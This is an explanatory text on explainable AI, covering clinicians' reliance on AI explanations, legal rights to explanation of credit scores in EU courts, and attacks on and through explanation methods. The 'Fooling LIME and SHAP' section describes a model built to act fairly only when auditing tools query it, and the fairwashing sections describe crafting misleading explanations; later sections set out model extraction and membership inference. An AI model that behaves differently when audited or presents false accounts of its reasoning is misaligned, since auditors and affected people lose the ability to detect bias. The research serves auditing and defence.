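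The online survey's participants were younger than average and were clinicians who make treatment decisions. Other specialists might understand heatmaps better. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues expected the usual time pressures of clinical practice to make such errors worse. But doctors on a ward can examine the patient again or ask a colleague.

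### Trust, usefulness and safety

Researchers have seldom tested whether explanations of medical AI protect anyone from a wrong prediction. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and clinicians found the explanations useful for their work in 20 of 22 studies. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered safety, and six tested it, for instance by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

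Almost two thirds of these studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. The largest had 118 participants, so the review doesn't include Jabbour's trial, which had almost four times as many. Six small experiments with different designs can't settle whether explanations make doctors safer, but they show that favourable ratings are poor evidence of safety. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

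*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) was one of the two studies that found harm. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and a prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed. They saw three kinds of explanation for every patient, including SHAP scores, after watching a video on how to read them. They knew that some predictions were wrong. Half were, and on average the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. They must therefore have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every correct one.

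The explanations may not have caused this high agreement, because Bergomi and colleagues had no group that saw only the predictions. They also showed the five correct predictions first, so the clinicians had time to gain confidence in the model before it began to fail. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and some clinicians may have had good reasons to disagree with that decision.

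The other study that found harm did compare different amounts of explanation. It gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model. Ud Din and colleagues report that the extra detail made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

Explanations may also add little when the model is good. In another study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the gain from the heatmaps was not statistically significant. In the review's only test during live clinical work, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps from an accurate model and did not change their diagnoses.

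### Following advice more often

When a model's advice is usually right, people can become more accurate by following it more often without thinking, even if they are no better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from better judgment in an experiment that asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers selected the cars so that exactly 75% of its advice was correct.

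One group saw only the overall verdict. A second also saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The first group made the right decision 61.8% of the time and the fourth 66.9%. Everyone could have reached 75% by accepting every verdict.

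The fourth group did better because it followed more advice of both kinds. It accepted 77.4% of the correct verdicts, compared with 67.8% in the first group. But it rejected only 35.4% of the incorrect ones, compared with 43.8%. This paid off because correct verdicts were three times as common. If people kept accepting and rejecting verdicts at the same rates with a less accurate model, the advantage would disappear and then reverse:

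| Share of advice that is correct | Decisions correct, verdict only | Decisions correct, fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The lower rows are the relevant ones for a biased model, which may be right about most patients but wrong about nearly everyone in one group.

Showing the separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations made them accept more correct advice but didn't measurably change how often they rejected incorrect advice. Mishra and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

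People also misread the separate verdicts. When the photographs and specifications pointed to the same answer, they took this as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the advice to be no more accurate in those cases. When the verdicts conflicted, people behaved much as they did when they weren't shown the conflict. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign in ordinary use, so relying on it may serve people well elsewhere. The participants also weren't trained appraisers. But the extra information didn't protect them against bad advice, and Jabbour's trial raises the same concern.

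Results across the field are mixed. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Attempts to improve it, with explanations or by other means, succeeded in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all the participants were novices. Mishra and colleagues also cite an analysis combining many experiments, which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

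### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In these experiments, checking an explanation may have been nearly as much work as solving the problem without help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this accounts for many of the disappointing results. The paper treats overreliance as a choice, often an unconscious one. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. For example, if an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, catching every error is worth 10 cents per question. If a right answer earns one cent, catching every error is worth a fifth of a cent per question, so few people will bother.

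To test this, they used mazes, whose difficulty they could vary. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants first practised with feedback, so they could learn that the AI made mistakes, and then worked without feedback.

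In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in an additional analysis, raised accuracy. Solving a maze that large is slow, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is quick. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right, up"), readers had to trace it through the maze step by step, and overreliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone.

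In another version, the path turned blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted any of the three wrong suggestions they each saw. The sample was small, however, and zero errors in 45 decisions would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, even if all the decisions were independent.

A further experiment varied the reward instead of the explanation. Its 114 participants earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they relied less on wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. The highlighted paths also reduced overreliance among these new participants, repeating the main result.

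The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance under a certain condition. However, errors were easier to confirm in the mazes than they usually are in medicine. Anyone can see that a route is wrong if it goes through a wall, but a heatmap on the collarbones shows only that the model had a bad reason for its diagnosis. The patient may still have pneumonia, so the clinician has to make the diagnosis from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed their explanations to reveal every error, while explanations of real models may be unfaithful.

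Their argument suggests testing a medical explanation by whether it gives the doctor something to check in less time than the diagnosis would take. A model that reports a fracture and marks its exact location on the X-ray might pass, because a radiologist can look there, although a fracture the model missed would have no mark to check. A model that reports a general impression of pneumonia and highlights a large, vague area probably would not pass.

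### Making people think first

Designers can also leave the explanation unchanged and make it harder to accept the advice without thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with such "cognitive forcing" designs, one of which makes people wait before they can see the AI's explanation. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong predictions but also made people reject more correct ones, which offset the benefit. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by staff preference might well choose a less effective version.

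In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, both studies with a positive safety result used designs made specifically to prevent blind acceptance. One approach, "frictional AI", deliberately makes quick agreement harder, while the other, "judicial" explanations, sets contrasting explanations against each other. Diagnostic accuracy in one of the two studies rose slightly, from 78.8% to 80.9%, but doctors would have to make the extra effort on every case, including the large majority in which the model is right.

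Training may not be enough to solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. The trial had no comparison to show whether they would have done worse without the course.

### Validation instead of explanation

Two years before Jabbour's results, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that medicine should not depend on explanations at all. They thought current methods were unlikely to fulfil three hopes for explainable AI in decisions about individual patients: winning health workers' trust, making decisions transparent and reducing bias. They recommended rigorous validation instead, both internal (on patients from the same places as the training data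 but left out of it) and external (on patients from elsewhere). They also warned against requiring explanations before AI can be used in clinics.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* makes a related argument, cautioning against post-hoc explanations. These are currently the only way to meet a legal requirement to explain a black-box model. The objection doesn't apply to readable models such as the one that exposed the asthma problem.

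Validation can find a bias like the one in Jabbour's trial without asking doctors to interpret anything. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are 80 or over. The model predicts pneumonia for all 100 of these older patients, but only 30 have it. If it is right about 90% of the 900 younger patients, its overall accuracy is 84%, which might look acceptable. Breaking the results down by age would reveal that its accuracy is 30% in the oldest group. Jabbour called for careful validation to identify biased behaviour before anyone uses a model.

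One answer to Ghassemi's argument is that somebody has to choose the right groups. Age is an obvious choice, but few hospitals would think of comparing X-rays with and without a particular image filter, the cue behind the COPD bias. A developer who looked through enough heatmaps might think of it. This use of explanations is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, which was about decisions for individual patients. A developer has time to look for patterns across thousands of cases and can test a suspicion before acting on it, as DeGrave and Janizek did by swapping the letters on X-rays.

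Validation can also miss a model's fault, because it compares the model with records that may contain the same fault, as they did for asthma in the pneumonia model. Testing that model at another hospital would not have revealed the fault if that hospital also sent asthmatics straight to intensive care.

Validation measures a model's average accuracy. A model that is right about 95% of similar patients may still be wrong about the one being treated, and the doctor has to decide whether to follow it. Much of the demand for explanations comes from this need. But in Jabbour's trial, doctors did worse with a biased model and its explanations than with no model. Until explanations have been shown to help in such cases, a validated error rate for similar patients is probably more useful to doctors.

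Testing the model alone also doesn't show how well doctors will do with it. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 helped the physicians far less than its own score would have suggested, apparently because they failed to use good advice.

Sánchez therefore recommends measuring clinicians directly, with and without assistance. A Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women did this for AI-supported reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cases. People can accept this result without understanding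 how the system reads a mammogram, though it applies only to that system in that screening programme.

The measurements without assistance matter because doctors who get used to AI may become less able to catch its errors. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and can't exclude other causes, but if AI caused the decline, a hospital that relies on doctors to correct a model may find them less able to do so each year.

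## Explanations owed to the person affected

Someone turned down for a loan by a model usually sees only the refusal. A scoring system can be accurate on average and still be wrong about particular people, for example because a debt on file belongs to somebody else. Such errors can persist for years, since a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. The applicant may know that the record is wrong but not that the decision depended on it, and so has no specific grounds for contesting the decision.

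The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. When it allows such a decision for a contract or with the person's consent, the person may give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation until the EU's highest court ruled on the question in February 2025.

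### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the score. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a protected trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

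CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city rejected her application because it thought the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She challenged this in the Vienna Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score it had sent CK showed very good credit, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the score she received would have failed the first of the five steps, because it would have described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her.

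The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

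The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in reaching a result such as a credit profile. Even if its system is complex, the company must give an explanation that is concise, easy to understand, and clear about which of the person's data it used. A complex formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

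The court reasoned that people need the explanation mainly to contest the decision. Someone given a 40-term formula may be able to recompute the score and still not know which entry to dispute. However, CK would have to take a short summary on trust, whereas an expert can check a formula. The Vienna court had asked whether people must be able to verify what a company tells them, and the ruling does not expressly require companies to give them the means. It does entitle CK to see the credit profile the operator received, and it requires the company to explain why that profile differed from the result it sent her.

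A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data can't simply refuse. It must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. An authority that holds the formula can also check the company's summary against it, if it has the staff, which partly solves the problem of verification.

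### A counterfactual explanation for a loan

The Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised in a 2018 law journal article, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). A common way to find one is to search for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

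$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{approve}$$

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *x′* is an altered version of it, *f* is the lender's model, and *d* measures how far *x′* is from *x*.

Suppose a lender gives one point for every €1,000 of annual income and two points for every year in the current job. It deducts ten points for each missed payment and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant earns €40,000, has had the same job for five years and has one missed payment on file. The score is 40 + 10 − 10 = 40, so the lender refuses. An income of €50,000, ten years in the job or no missed payment would each have raised the score to 50.

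The applicant can now check the missed payment. If the bank recorded it by mistake, the applicant can have it corrected, which brings the score to 50. If the lender still refuses, either its explanation was false or its rule has changed. A statement that payment history was "an important factor" would be much harder to prove false. The applicant can also object to the rule itself, for instance because it penalises people who changed jobs after caring for a child.

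But the lender decides which counterfactual to give. The smallest change could be €10,000 of income, five years in a job or one missed payment, depending on how *d* compares euros with years and payments. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how a bank could abuse this freedom. A bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason could tell a refused applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have too.

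Suppose the lender in the example secretly adds ten points for members of group B, and the applicant belongs to group A. With those ten points, the applicant would have had 50 and received the loan. The three original counterfactuals are still true, but none of them mentions the group.

A lender can also treat groups very differently without using group membership. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the lender approves 600 from B and 300 from A because people in A tend to have spent less time in their jobs. The lender could give each of the 1,100 refused applicants a true and useful counterfactual. An applicant from A who asked whether belonging to group B would have changed the decision would learn that this change alone would not. The gap shows up only if someone counts approvals by group, just as the bias in Amsterdam's Smart Check showed up only in its error rates.

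In April 2025, a German regional court ordered a more complete breakdown from a company that had sent scores about a woman to several banks (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The company had to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. This gives the company less choice about what to disclose. The court also anticipated that removing just one of several similar items might not change the score. If a lender deducts ten points from anyone with a credit card, however many cards they have, then removing one of three cards changes nothing, so each card seems not to matter. The court therefore required the company to group such items and give the score without the whole group.

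### What applicants can claim in 2026

The GDPR right applies only if the score largely decided the outcome, and a refused applicant can't see how the bank reached its decision. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made the score's role easier to prove in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) explains that courts now presume the score caused a refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score.

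Germany's top civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim that explaining its weights would reveal a protected algorithm. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighted those ratings. SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden, which must examine each score separately. The judges also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

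Hubrig objects that people can claim the fuller explanation only after they have lost something because of a score, such as a loan or a flat. This is a weakness if the aim is to find faults early. A mistake that affects thousands of people will emerge through individual complaints, each from someone already harmed who had the patience to pursue it.

Borrowers have had a broader right since 20 November 2026, when the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. According to SmarterArticles, it covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation and a review of the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) considers the GDPR an important guide to what these explanations should contain, because the wording is similar, but notes that not everyone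 agrees. The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under the GDPR for unlawful automated decisions and for telling people too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

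### Hiding racial bias from LIME and SHAP

Dun & Bradstreet's information contradicted its own assessment of CK, which gave the Vienna court a reason to doubt it. A company that planned ahead could avoid such contradictions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that wants to use a biased model and a regulator who can query the model but not look inside it. The regulator runs LIME or SHAP, the attribution methods introduced earlier, and approves the model if the explanations show no sign of bias.

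Both methods query a model with altered copies of a real record, many of which don't resemble any real person. To imitate LIME, the researchers added random noise to every value in a record, so a defendant might end up with 2.4 prior offences. To imitate SHAP, they replaced some of a record's values with values from a small set of typical records, which can produce combinations that rarely occur. A company can train a detector to distinguish real records from altered ones and build its model around it:

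$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the biased model and *ψ* is a harmless one. The combined model *e* discriminates against real people but gives harmless answers when an explanation method queries it. It works like a backdoor triggered by artificial-looking inputs. LIME fits its simple sum mostly to answers from *ψ*, so it may describe those answers accurately and still misrepresent how the model treated the person.

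Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 Broward County defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They made the biased models as extreme as possible. The defendant model rated every African American high risk and everyone else low risk, and the loan model used only gender. The harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race for defendants and communities, and repayments as a share of income for loans.

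In one defendant's case, LIME originally gave race a weight of −0.42 and all other features zero. After the attack, it gave race zero and the invented feature 0.42. For records held back from training, the table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from the top of the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the original biased model.

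| Data (sensitive feature) | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (race) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities (race) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants (gender) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the originals every time, so the company could hide its bias without changing any decisions. SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless model used two invented features instead of one, the attack succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Because SHAP's scores must account for the whole output, they tend to spread over several features, including race.

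According to the paper's introduction, the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important in any test case, but the SHAP results don't support this. If the attack fails for 16% of defendants, a regulator who checks the explanations for ten defendants has about an 83% chance of seeing race at the top of at least one. With two invented features, the chance is about 98%. One such explanation ought to be enough to start an investigation, although a regulator who only looked at averages might miss it.

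The attack also depends on the detector's accuracy. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that makes no mistakes. LIME was very easy to fool once the score passed 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to have some effect at about 0.45, but it hid the bias completely only with a very accurate detector. Changing LIME's settings made no difference to the attack. The researchers built all these models themselves, so the experiment shows what a dishonest company could do, not how often companies do it. They left open whether methods that use gradients are also vulnerable.

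### Choosing an explanation that looks fair

A company can also leave its model alone and look for a flattering description of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name, which they define as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches through short lists of if-then rules for ones that imitate a model closely but look fairer than it is. It minimises

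$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

The error is the share of people for whom the rules and the model disagree. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a favourable prediction. *K* is the number of rules, and *β* sets how much a fair appearance matters compared with accuracy.

The researchers first imagined a group of people suing a company and demanding one explanation for all its decisions about them. In census data, a model that predicted high incomes had a 13-percentage-point gap between men and women. LaundryML found rules that agreed with the model for 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, the rules agreed 74.8% of the time and reduced the apparent gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8.

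These explanations are risky for the company because they don't fit everyone. The rules would give the wrong outcome for about 92 of 1,000 people suing over the income model, and about 252 of 1,000 suing over the reoffending model. People who compared their cases could notice this.

An individual who complains alone has no such protection. In the second scenario, Aïvodji and colleagues produced a separate list of rules for each person by imitating the model only on similar people. They did this for 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose local comparison group showed a gap between men and women. With *β* at 0.9, they found rules for each woman that gave the correct outcome for her and showed no gap. The law gives the right to an explanation to one person at a time, which is the situation a dishonest company can exploit most easily.

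In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such rules can also justify later decisions about people outside the original group, and can carry over to other models. They expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that imitate a model well. If some show a large gap between groups and others almost none, the company could choose from very different explanations, so the one it presents is poor evidence that the model is fair.

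### Checking the model instead of its explanation

An explanation method that generates realistic records would be much harder to fool in the way Slack and colleagues did. In their tests, both methods identified race as the most important feature when the detector could not tell altered records from real ones. But realistic records also preserve correlations. If race and neighbourhood usually go together, a method may attribute some of race's effect to neighbourhood, which makes the explanation less clear even for a model that was not built to deceive.

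Running both LIME and SHAP is an easy first check, since the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. An attacker who expected both could presumably train a detector for both kinds of record. Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one against the same attack. None of this would stop fairwashing, because in that case the company itself supplies the explanation.

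An auditor with access to the model and real data has better options. Anyone who could read such a disguised model's code would find the detector. An auditor who can only query the model can take real records, change only race and see whether the decisions change, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped letters between X-rays. These records still look mostly real, so the detector would probably pass them to the biased model.

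Access to the model also lets an auditor detect the simplest kind of fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues used FairML, a tool that queries a model and ranks features by their influence, on both the income model and the rules that were supposed to explain it. FairML ranked gender second for the model and last for the rules, so an auditor who accepted the rules would have missed gender's influence on the model. But the auditor also has to confirm that the company is presenting the model it really uses, as CK's case shows. One way is to compare the model's answers with past decisions.

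The most direct test of bias is to compare outcomes across groups, which requires no explanation. The disguised classifier for defendants rated 100% of African Americans high risk and 0% of everyone else. Comparing those rates would have exposed the bias that LIME missed in every held-back case. The comparison also reveals bias that works through job tenure or neighbourhood, which a truthful explanation could describe without mentioning a group. However, the auditor needs to know each person's group, and a gap in approvals may partly reflect real differences in who repays.

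A count of approvals can't show whether CK's own refusal was a mistake. If a bureau has recorded somebody else's debt under her name, its approval rates may still be even across groups, and a counterfactual would be far more useful to her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanation methods alone don't satisfy the right to contest a decision, and examines whether European law also entitles people to further evidence. Someone who suspects bias would need that evidence to include other people's results. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that objects to sharing those results must give them to an authority or a court, which decides whether the applicant sees them.

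## Explanations that leak data and models

The counterfactuals that let a refused applicant check the lender's decision could also help a rival copy the lender's model. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, separates attacks on explanations, such as the disguised models that fooled LIME and SHAP, from attacks that use explanations against the AI system. An explanation that attackers can use this way fails the last of the five steps because it creates a new fault while addressing an old one.

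### Copying a model

The lender's score is a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j$$

With *d* inputs, an outsider has to find *d* weights and one constant, which takes *d* + 1 predictions for suitably different applicants. The lender uses three inputs, so four scores are enough. The applicant with €40,000, five years in the job and one missed payment scored 40. Changing that application by €1,000 more alone gives 41, one more year alone gives 42, and a second missed payment alone gives 30. The weights must therefore be 1, 2 and −10, and the constant is 0.

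In a linear model, the gradient (how fast the output changes with each input) is the list of weights, so one gradient explanation reveals all of them. The applicant can then calculate the constant from their inputs and score. If the model has 1,000 inputs, one explained decision reveals as much as 1,001 predictions without explanations.

The applicant's three counterfactuals reveal just as much. Another €10,000, another five years or one fewer missed payment would each have been just enough to reach the threshold, so each must be worth the same number of points. A rival who saw the refusal letter and the application, and guessed that the lender uses a weighted sum, could reproduce all of the lender's decisions.

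Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to neural networks. They first considered a network with one layer of hidden units, each of which is either off or adds a weighted sum of the inputs. While the same units are on, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When one unit switches, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution, so comparing gradients reveals the units one by one. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. Each query returns 785 numbers (the gradient and the output), so recovering all the parameters generally takes at least 100 queries. Under some assumptions about the weights, their method comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum.

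They then trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' outputs and gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after ten queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. For two larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy versions of the image, gave practically no protection. The explanation service in these experiments was hypothetical.

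Counterfactuals also help attackers copy complicated models, because each one marks a point close to where the decision changes. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of such attacks. In one study, a copy built from 1,000 queries agreed with a census income model about 93% of the time. Offering several varied counterfactuals made copying even easier, but an applicant who can't change jobs needs to hear about other options.

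### The Proofpoint email filter

Outsiders have copied a commercial model using its scores, which reveal less than an explanation would. Proofpoint's email filtering software for companies wrote spam scores into the headers of the messages it processed. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that someone who collected these scores could build a copy of the classifier and learn from it how to write emails that score well.

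Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam or at all to detect viruses. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. These are good reasons to doubt that a copy would have let many malicious emails through, although they come from the company with the most to lose. The database entry describes what an attacker could do but doesn't report any damage.

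Customers used the header to see how the filter had scored a message. Proofpoint told them they could remove it without making the filter less effective. Administrators who removed the header to stop the leak made the filter less transparent and lost a way to investigate misfiled mail.

Secrecy matters more for a spam filter than for a lender's credit-scoring model. A spammer can easily reword a message and still sell the same thing. A loan applicant who learns that missed payments lower a credit score by ten points can mostly respond by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. If someone copies the model, the lender's main loss is commercial, and the copy could benefit the public if researchers used it to look for bias that the lender would not let them test for.

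### Whose records an explanation gives away

Explanations can also expose people in the training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If a clinic trained the model only on patients with HIV, confirming that the record was used reveals that the person has HIV.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested on six datasets whether explanations reveal which records a model was trained on. They trained models on half of the records and had an attacker guess which half each record came from, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker looked at how much each record's attribution scores varied. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples hardly affect the output, and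 their scores stay close to zero.

The attack using gradients beat guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. It failed on two image collections, where gradients varied too much from picture to picture. It also failed on census records and records of diabetic patients, as did every other attack the researchers tried there. The models trained on those last two datasets had barely memorised anything. The census model was 85% accurate on both old and new records, whereas the Texas model was 98% accurate on its training records and 52% accurate on new ones.

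Integrated gradients and LRP leaked about as much as plain gradients or somewhat less. SmoothGrad and LIME leaked nothing the attacker could use, but Shokri and colleagues counted this against them. Because both methods rely on unrealistic altered records, they may miss what the model has memorised. (The LIME test was also small, and in that setting the gradient attack failed on the shopping records too.)

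An attacker who combined explanations with the model's predictions and errors did no better than one who used only the best of the three. A company that already publishes detailed confidence scores might therefore gain little privacy by withholding explanations.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) found that LIME and SmoothGrad do leak under a stronger attack. They measured the share of training images the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. With LIME on a standard set of photographs, that share was 10.26%. Among 10,000 training images and 10,000 others, the attacker would correctly flag 1,026 and wrongly flag 10. Overall accuracy would be only about 55%, but nearly all the flagged images would be training images. Occlusion leaked little, with a share of about 1% or less on all three image datasets.

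These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers reported the best of 20 runs and gave the attacker some of the real training images. Without those images, LIME's figure fell to 4.6%. An earlier version of the attack, which learned from members and non-members of the same kind, identified at most about 0.5%.

#### Explanations that show training records

Training-point ranking explains an output by listing influential training examples. This can help a developer trace a fault, but it also reveals training data directly. Shokri and colleagues found that when a model is queried with a record from its training data, the explanation often lists that same record, so an attacker can be certain it was used in training. They used simple models trained on about 2,000 records. The table shows how often this happened when the explanation listed five examples.

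| Group | Share of dataset | Records revealed |
|---|---|---|
| All diabetic patients | 100% | 63% |
| Patients under 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| African American patients | 19% | 66% |
| White patients | 75% | 62% |
| Everyone in the census data | 100% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 1% |

The model depends more on unusual records because few others resemble them, which makes them more exposed. But a record from a small group isn't always unusual in this sense. Almost nobody under 20 in the census data had a high income, so the model could predict their incomes without relying on any one person's record. The result for young children is also uncertain because 0.2% of 2,000 records is four children, although the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

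#### Explanations that expose their recipient

A person can be exposed even if the model never trained on their record. For a linear model with independent features, a Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Suppose the lender's applicants earn €35,000 on average, and one applicant shares an explanation that gives income a score of +5. Anyone who knows that each €1,000 of income adds one point can work out that this applicant earns €40,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which researchers reconstructed people's inputs from Shapley values on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, though less accurately than in this example. In another study, researchers inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model didn't use them, because other features revealed them. An explanation letter may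 therefore need the same protection as the application.

### Hidden reasoning and distillation

Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on privacy attacks through language models' explanations. The conflict between explaining a model and protecting it from copying is already familiar, however, because a language model's written reasoning is valuable training material. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If those outputs include written reasoning, the new model can imitate the steps as well as the answer.

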